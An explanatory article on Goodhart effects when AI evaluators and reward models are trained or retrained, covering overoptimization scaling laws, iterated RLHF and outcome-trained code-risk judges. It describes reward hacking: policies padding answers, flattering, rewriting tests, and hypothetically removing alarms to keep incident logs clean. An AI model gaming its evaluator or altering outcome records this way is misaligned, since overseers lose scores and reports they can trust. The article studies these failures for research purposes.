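# Goodhart effects when evaluators are trained on downstream outcomes

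## Evaluators, outcomes and Goodhart's law

Many AI systems and human institutions depend on an evaluator, a model or person that scores proposed actions and so determines which go ahead. The policy is the system that proposes the actions, and its developers train it to propose actions that score higher. The true goal is what the developers or users want, and it may go unmeasured. Evaluators make mistakes, so their operators often correct them by comparing their approvals with recorded outcomes, which are the measured results of actions already taken.

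Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with a goal once people or machines optimize for the measure. Training the evaluator on downstream outcomes fixes some of the resulting failures, but it leaves others in place and can produce new ones, because the policy keeps adapting to whatever the evaluator currently rewards.

### The loop

In one example, a coding assistant (the policy) proposes changes to a company's software. A judge model (the evaluator) scores how likely each change is to be safe, and changes that score above a threshold go into the live product. Over the following weeks, engineers log which of them broke something. The developers retrain the judge on that log, so that it gives lower scores to changes resembling the ones that failed, and then train the assistant against the new judge. The assistant then starts writing different changes,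 so the retrained judge must score code optimized against itself after learning from code optimized against its predecessor.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this mutual adjustment evaluator–policy co-adaptation in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They hypothesize that it often stabilizes the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

Meta already runs most of the loop. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe the company's Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault for users. Their training period covered 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused such a fault. In a later test period, blocking the 10% of changes that their best model rated riskiest would have caught 42.3% of the faults. They warn that the model may degrade over time and need periodic retraining.

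By 2026 the score had become one gate in RADAR, a larger system that lets low-risk changes go live without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed more than 331,000. Some come from an AI agent that follows preset instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies for automatic landing only if its changes caused no production incident in the previous 60 days and engineers seldom reverted or rejected them. The paper does not describe training the agent to earn better risk scores. Still, runbooks with clean records can land more changes, which is already a mild form of selection on recorded outcomes.

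### Rewards, reward models and distance

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward actions that earned more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and it gradually learns to heat the room when it is cold.

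Nobody can write down such a simple rule for a good answer to a question. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any output, to agree with those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

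Equal scores give each option a probability of one half, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The coding judge can be trained without pairs because each code change in its training data is labeled by whether it broke something. Lambert calls a model trained on success and failure labels an outcome reward model.

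A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both training against a reward model and best-of-n selection shift the outputs users see away from the starting policy's. KL divergence measures this shift as the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. If a policy used to give short answers half the time and now gives them 90% of the time, the divergence on that one feature is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Taking the best of 100 outputs gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats. Developers commonly reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, because a reward model is least reliable on outputs far from those it was trained on, and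 there true quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

Reward hacking means getting a high score through behavior that the designers would not want if they understood it. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored outputs. A separate measure of true reward stayed near zero, and by the end the answers had grown to the length limit. Some theorists reserve the term for cases in which true performance falls, which would exclude this one. The wider definition is more useful for monitoring a live system, because a score that rises without any benefit is already a fault.

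### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that explain this collapse and often occur together.

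Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. The applicant with the best test result out of a hundred was probably lucky as well as able. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the top readings understate the likely damage.

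In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure intervenes and changes what it tracks. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their marks on two related tests, and afterwards one mark predicts the other less well. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

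A code judge can suffer all four kinds of Goodhart effect. The causal kind is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because it can arise from a helpful feature. When the Diff Risk Score blocks a change, Meta shows the author the reasons and ways to lower the score. Abreu and colleagues preferred predictors that authors could act on, and one predictor in their regression model is the number of files in the change. An author who splits one risky change into five small ones could lower the score of each without making the whole set any safer.

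### The best of a hundred

Outcome data work best in the regressional case, which is also simple enough to calculate. Suppose each action has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's score is that value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The policy proposes 100 actions, and the one with the highest score is carried out.

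Scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected true value and expected error are therefore each about 1.8.

This is the winner's curse, known from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value most. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved a general version for decision analysis, in which whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and the estimates have standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

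Suppose the operators accurately record the true value of each winner over many rounds. Winners that scored 3 are worth 1.5 on average, and those that scored 4 are worth 2. Retraining on these records teaches the evaluator to halve its original scores. It then predicts about 1.8 for the typical winner, which is what the typical winner is worth. Data on winners alone are enough here because the choice depended only on the score, so at any given score the winners are no different from the rest.

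Even in this favorable setting, the correction improves only the accuracy of the forecast. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same action wins and the result is no better. To choose better actions, the evaluator has to learn which features of an action are associated with error. If retraining also halved the standard deviation of the error, the winner's expected value would rise to about 2.2, compared with 2.5 for a perfect evaluator.

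The rule also goes out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the policy, trained against the evaluator, learns to add one point of error to everything it proposes. The halved scores are then half a point too high until the next retraining. Retraining will remove this excess too if outcomes are still measured accurately, but the evaluator will stay one round behind as long as the policy keeps changing.

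The even split depends on the bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, selecting ever harder on the score eventually gains nothing, because the extreme scores are almost all error. Outcome data can then improve the choice itself as well as recalibrate the scores, because an evaluator fitted to that data would rank a moderately high score above an enormous one.

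### Three gaps

The calculation assumed that operators record the true value and that winners are representative of everything else. Real systems have three separate gaps, and retraining directly affects only one.

The gap between score and recorded outcome, 3.5 against 1.8 in the example, can be wide for reasons other than noise. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers judged plausible but wrong software patches. Anthropic's Haiku model, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 of them, and 16 of those reviews named the defect that made the patch wrong. The model may have judged the broken behavior to be outside the task, but the study did not settle this. Either way, those approvals would appear as mistakes in a log of later failures, which the developers could train on.

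An evaluator retrained on recorded outcomes learns to match the record, so it inherits any gap between the record and the true goal. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own data. Engineers may fix a fault without filing an incident, some reverts are only precautions, and when several changes land close together it can be hard to tell which one did the damage. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Prime Video, started from 377 incident reports and ended with 149 commits that the researchers could tie to an incident with high confidence. This labeling is careful, but it favors faults that are easy to trace. A policy trained against such an evaluator gains nothing by avoiding slow or diffuse damage that is never logged.

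Finally, outcomes are known only for the changes that are released, so the data don't show whether a change the judge blocked would have broken anything. RADAR's changes cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but this figure reflects the ease of the cases as well as the quality of the review. The system selects low-risk changes, and, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, nobody assigned changes to it at random. Human review of the remaining changes distorts the data further. If an engineer repairs a dangerous change before release, it is recorded as harmless, and a model trained on that record may learn that similar changes are safe.

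### Three uses of an outcome

Much also depends on where the outcome enters the loop. In the coding example, it serves as a training label for the judge. The judge learns from past failures, but it can only predict the outcome of a new change, and the assistant trains against that prediction. The assistant can therefore raise its score by producing whatever the judge has wrongly learned to associate with safety.

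An outcome can instead be shown to a human rater. For example, an engineer might read a crash report before grading the change that led to the crash. The rater no longer has to predict what the change will do, so a persuasive description of a bad change has less influence on the grade. The grade is still a human judgment, though, and it depends on which consequences the rater sees and how much the rater attributes to bad luck.

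The outcome can also be the reward itself, with no evaluator in between, as when an assistant earns a point for each change that passes its tests. In practice, training uses a record of the outcome, which a policy can sometimes alter. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests among the known forms of reward hacking by coding agents, and an assistant rewarded for having few logged incidents could in principle earn its reward by removing the alarms. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) supports using outcomes directly as rewards, claiming that reality is the one reward function a model can predict but not game. That may be true of reality itself, but it doesn't extend to a record the policy can alter. Outcomes can also arrive late. A fault that surfaces three weeks after release can't affect the reward until then, which is one practical reason to train an evaluator to predict it.

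## A reward model that is never updated

In the simplest version of the loop, developers train a reward model once, freeze it, and train the policy against it for as long as they choose. They never use downstream outcomes to update the reward model, so this version is the baseline for judging whether retraining it helps.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to true quality when the reward model is never updated. They wanted to find where overoptimization begins, which is the point in training after which a higher score from the reward model no longer means a better result by the true goal. They also studied how overoptimization depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

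### The gold-model design

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model instead. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the company's InstructGPT project as the truth, so they called it the gold reward model.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels as they would be on human choices. The standard training set held 90,000 comparisons, with 10,000 more set aside for testing. The researchers then optimized the policy against one frozen proxy at a time, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score during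 optimization. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge," with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

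### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold reward R then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β governs how strongly the curve bends back down. Both come from fitting the data, separately for each method. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from the number of samples, as KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

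Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

With illustrative coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection gives these values:

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
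| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

True quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2. A developer who takes the best of 22,000 answers gets the same true quality as one who takes the best of 6, but uses several thousand times as much compute. The developer can't detect the decline from the proxy score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and returns to zero at about 150 nats. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n only picks among answers that the starting policy already produces, while each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy from the previous step. KL divergence is therefore a poor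 way to compare the amount of optimization in two methods. Plotted against the proxy score, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaks at a slightly higher gold score.

Noise of the kind in the best-of-a-hundred calculation can't explain the fall in gold reward, because there a higher score always meant a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers because they were better throughout its training data, and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

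### Larger proxies, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n selection, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β fell as proxy size increased. A larger proxy therefore makes the peak later and higher but does not remove it.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no simple pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas 8,000 distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

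Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than a smaller one because it started from a higher level. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The study tried only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

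At any given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty stopped the policy at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, as ending the training run early would have done. To stop at the right point, a developer still has to know where that curve peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show it. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to their training settings.

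### The same curve in later work

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. This might seem to leave no proxy to overoptimize.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump anyway. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the allowed KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Models with a loose KL limit often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning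 formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

Their explanation is that preference pairs leave too much undetermined. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. DPO then only requires the policy to make the two equally likely. The policy can give each a probability of one half, or make both very unlikely and move nearly all the probability to an answer C that nobody rated. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

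Recent models still show the effect. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. In each case, the judge was the same model with a grading prompt, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. Expert scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even at their best checkpoints, the two policies had achieved only 8% and 39% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

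*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) addresses the missing rule for data size by extending the best-of-a-hundred calculation. M comparisons include at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so at most they allow picking the best of those 2M. For normally distributed rewards, the expected best of m draws grows roughly as √(2 log m) standard deviations. A KL budget of K nats separately caps the gain at √(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

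To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a linear fit in M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but those for the larger proxies favor the square root. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Increasing the amount of data 500-fold, from M = 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

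The result also implies that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimize, should grow in step with log M. Each doubling of the data then justifies about 0.7 more nats, which in best-of-n selection means doubling n. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting and reweighting sampled answers and did not train a policy, so its accuracy for full reinforcement learning is still unknown. They also fixed the comparisons in advance, so their limit applies to a frozen reward model. They leave open what happens when developers choose new comparisons as the policy changes.

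### Why accuracy on old answers misleads

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. The pairs typically come from older models or from the policy before training. Optimization pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores unusually high, and such answers are rare in the test set. A set of 10,000 pairs contains about one answer that scores as high as the best of 22,000, so a reward model could misjudge every such answer and lose almost no measured accuracy.

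Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward model's accuracy on an existing dataset can differ widely from its accuracy on the policy's own answers. A reward model that they trained on an existing dataset was right on 76.2% of pairs from that dataset, but on only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy before the reward model was used to train it. Another, trained entirely on the policy's own answers, was right on 63.0% of the dataset pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. A developer looking only at the existing dataset would pick the first, yet reward models with that profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

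Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly equal scores to the answers the policy was likely to produce. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models, because differences in reward drive the learning.

Held-out accuracy still partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Drawing the test answers from the model to be optimized did not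 consistently improve the prediction. For reinforcement learning, a better test was to compare top-ranked answers with middling ones. This fits the idea that accuracy matters most on the kinds of answers the policy will produce as it is optimized, which may be rare among its starting answers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, shows the same contrast between methods. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. In reinforcement learning, the scores identified weak reward models but did not distinguish decent ones from good ones. Some top-scoring reward models gave poor results when they came from a different base model than the policy.

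### When a frozen evaluator fails and when it holds

True quality can fall without rising first. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school math problems, with frozen language models judging whether each answer was correct. In each of 12 pairings of judge and policy, accuracy on held-out problems rose by at most 4 percentage points on average. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In a typical error that the judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so using a judge caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the answer key.

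The strongest judge in the main experiments, with 7 billion parameters, did less damage. Accuracy stayed level while acceptance rose slowly, which suggests that a good enough evaluator may stay reliable through a short run without being updated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, a frozen reward calibrated on answers from four other models stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps.

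*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a frozen critic kept ranking good answers above bad ones about as well as before, except in one run where the policy had almost stopped finishing its answers. However, the best cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable scores varied between 0.33 and 0.64, while the critic's actual cutoff stayed at 0.52. An evaluator can therefore still rank answers well but approve too many or too few of them.

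Given these exceptions, the case for updating an evaluator depends on how far the policy has moved from the answers the evaluator was trained on. A frozen evaluator may be reliable for 100 steps and unreliable after 1,000, and developers can't detect that change with its original test set. They need fresh labels on the policy's current answers, which they can also use to retrain the evaluator between rounds.

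### The gold model is a stand-in too

In all the gold-model experiments, "true quality" means the score of another model, which can be higher for a worse answer. For the sponge riddle, the proxy picked, from 30,000 candidates, an answer describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, 0.48, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as an improvement.

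Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their design measures the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which human feedback taught a robotic hand only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their gold and proxy models also share an architecture, and a weakness common to both would never appear as a drop in gold reward. The experiments of Rafailov, Ye, Aouad and their colleagues have the same limitation, since models gave the verdicts there too.

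The 2022 policies were also too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might not hold once policies could. Retraining on gold labels would not solve either problem, since a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would still give the pothole the higher score.

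## A reward model retrained in rounds

Repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels and optimizing against it again is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, or iterated RLHF. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers train a new reward model on these choices, usually together with those from earlier rounds.
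4. They optimize a policy against the new reward model, and that policy writes the answers for the next round.

The reward model stays frozen during the fourth step, so a policy can still overoptimize within a round. But the new comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the last policy learned to produce, including many that the last reward model scored too highly. For example, if the first reward model overrated long answers, the first policy will pad its answers. Raters will then mark down the worst padding, and the second reward model can learn from their choices.

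### Poor calibration at high scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave an early account of the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained chat assistants on crowdworkers' choices. Their reward models for helpfulness were well calibrated on ordinary answers. When the scores implied a 73% chance that people would prefer one answer, people preferred it about 73% of the time. But the reward models picked the better answer less often when both answers in a pair had high scores.

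To see how this affected training, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against the first model only. Early in training, the two models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the second model's scores fell below the first's, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Bai and colleagues attributed this gap to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. Policies trained to score highly produce many such answers, so they used their best policies to collect new comparisons, then trained new reward models and policies from the old and new data combined.

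Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, so the researchers collected answers from several snapshots of their policies at once. Variety matters because a reward model learns only from differences within a pair. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing policy against a frozen reward model until almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. If raters compared two stories that both contained the word, the reward model could not learn from their choice whether the word belonged there.

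Bai and colleagues then ran a controlled test with two policies of 52 billion parameters. They trained the first policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers by early models. They trained the second policy's reward model on the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-n selection and policies from previous rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so including newer data helped even though the total amount was the same. Calibration remained a problem, because the reward models' predictions didn't match crowdworkers' ratings of the retrained policies. The final reward model was right on 74% of pairs from early models but only 67% of pairs from the newest policies, since better answers are harder to tell apart.

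### Four rounds against a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the loop with the gold-model design. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 chatbot instructions.

In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose between the answers. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint and then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. Their KL penalty was so weak that moving 200 nats from the starting policy reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except one configuration, which had four because computing power was limited. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen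 instructions with both the reward model and the gold model.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but changed little after the third. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration.

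Average scores also hid some of the disagreement between proxy and gold rewards. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two rewards after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round the distributions moved apart again at high divergence, fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still move outside that range.

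### Which comparisons to keep

By the fourth round the developers have four sets of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on the latest set only, on all four sets, and on a sample from all four no larger than one set. Each time they restarted the policy from the original model and used only the newest reward model.

Keeping all the data worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest set alone. Ensuring that no prompt appeared twice in the sample made little difference.

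These results help separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons used no more data than the first round's model, yet its policy avoided the first round's collapse, so the fresh data must account for the difference. Mixing in old comparisons without increasing the total added little, so most of the advantage of keeping all the data probably came from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The compute needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

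Training on old comparisons also protects the reward model against forgetting earlier corrections. Suppose the first reward model overrates flattery. The second corrects this, and the policy trained against it stops flattering. The third set of comparisons then contains no flattery, so a reward model trained without the earlier sets doesn't learn to penalize it. If the next policy restarts from the original model, it can learn to flatter again.

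In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found a strong effect of this kind in a small simulation. Their policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where true value peaked at one point, and a small neural network learned to predict that value from the policy's choices. The policy did not reliably reach the peak when the network trained on only the most recent 1, 50 or 500 samples, but it came close when the network trained on the full history.

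A much larger network mostly solved the problem with only 50 recent samples. The small network could not represent the whole landscape, so fitting it to the policy's current position could make it less accurate elsewhere. The simulation updated the network 4,000 times with five new samples each time, so it is better evidence about forgetting than about how many rounds a language model needs.

Policies can forget as well. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, trained with more than 1.4 million human comparisons collected in batches. For the early versions, Meta fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring answers from the version before. The third version, trained only on answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports, without figures, that this fixed the problem. The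 missing data were the policy's own training examples, and the reward model had kept its old comparisons.

Reward model training and policy training can call for different rules about which data to use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds and trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches.

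### Combining old and new reward models

Developers could instead keep the old reward models and drop the old data. Wolf and colleagues compared four ways of scoring an answer in round k:

- use only the newest reward model
- average the scores of all k models
- take the lowest of the k scores
- average the models' internal weights to make a single model

With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. Averaging the weights performed about as well as averaging the scores, except at intermediate divergences. Neither matched a single model trained on all the data. Every method still did much better than the first round.

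The ranking of the methods changed with the size of the reward model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of keeping all the data. Both methods need less computation for training but more during optimization, because every past reward model has to score every answer. Weight averaging avoids that extra computation. For small reward models, the newest one alone works as well as an ensemble and needs less computation.

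### Where to restart the policy

The third choice is which policy to optimize in the new round. Wolf and colleagues compared starting from the original model, from the latest policy, and from a blend of the last round's initial and final weights.

Restarting the policy was the most robust approach. It discards what the policy learned by exploiting the old reward model, but it also discards real progress, which limits how far the policy can improve. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers varied so little that training had few alternatives to reinforce. A restarted policy improved every round with the same sampled data, so the reward model's data did not cause the failure.

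The blend improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model. It did not fix the runs that had overoptimized most severely. A better reward model ranks the policy's answers more accurately, but it has nothing useful to reward once the policy has stopped producing good ones.

This might seem to contradict a prediction by Gao and colleagues, whose formula for iterated training assumes that the policy continues from one round to the next. They split a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, into k equal rounds and gave each round a fresh reward model with the same coefficients α and β. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

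R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the earlier illustrative values α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 4.5, the gold reward is 0.90 after one round, 1.52 after two, 1.89 after three and 2.14 after four. Each additional round adds less than the one before, which resembles the flattening that Wolf and colleagues observed.

The formula and the experiment differ in when each round stops. In the formula, four rounds split a distance of 4.5 into about 1.1 each, far short of the peak, so no round starts from a damaged policy. Wolf and colleagues optimized for a fixed 6,000 steps, which took the first policy well past its peak. Continuing from the latest policy is therefore reasonable if developers stop each round early, and they can use the fresh labels to check whether the policy is still improving.

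Gao and colleagues did not test the formula over several rounds, and they expect it to fail when rounds become very short. The formula also holds α fixed, so it predicts no reduction in the ordinary noise that α reflects. Training the reward model on a growing set of comparisons might reduce that noise too.

### Retraining without new labels

New comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead retrained the reward model on the old comparisons. They weighted each pair by the current policy's probability of writing both answers divided by the original policy's probability of writing them, so pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was count more.

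On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary training produced summaries that a gold model judged better than the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons. Two stages of the new method raised this win rate to 71.4%, and three raised it to 73.6%. But the method also changes the KL penalty, which at each new stage measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full three-stage method.

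The reweighting was very mild. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that had become e^100 times more likely then counted only about 10% more than before. Reweighting cannot supply labels for kinds of answers missing from the old data, so this method can only delay the need for new labels.

Gauthier and colleagues kept collecting labels and changed how the policy uses the reward model. Ordinary training does not account for the fact that the policy's current answers become later training data. Their method lowers the scores of answers the reward model probably overrates and raises the scores of those it probably underrates. It estimates these errors from how scores changed between the last two versions of the reward model, on the reasoning that a score that fell was probably too high.

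They tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Leaving out ties, the corrected policy won 54.6% of comparisons with a policy from ordinary iterated training, but 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties. A version that got the errors directly from the model supplying the labels won 63.2%. Most of the potential benefit therefore depends on knowing where the reward model is wrong, and developers lack that knowledge in practice.

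### Larger models and less perfect labels

Wolf and colleagues used a policy that is tiny by current standards and only four rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. Experience at Anthropic and Meta suggests that collecting fresh comparisons and keeping old ones also helps at larger scale. But neither company measured overoptimization across rounds as closely, so the claim that gains flatten after three rounds is based on the small models.

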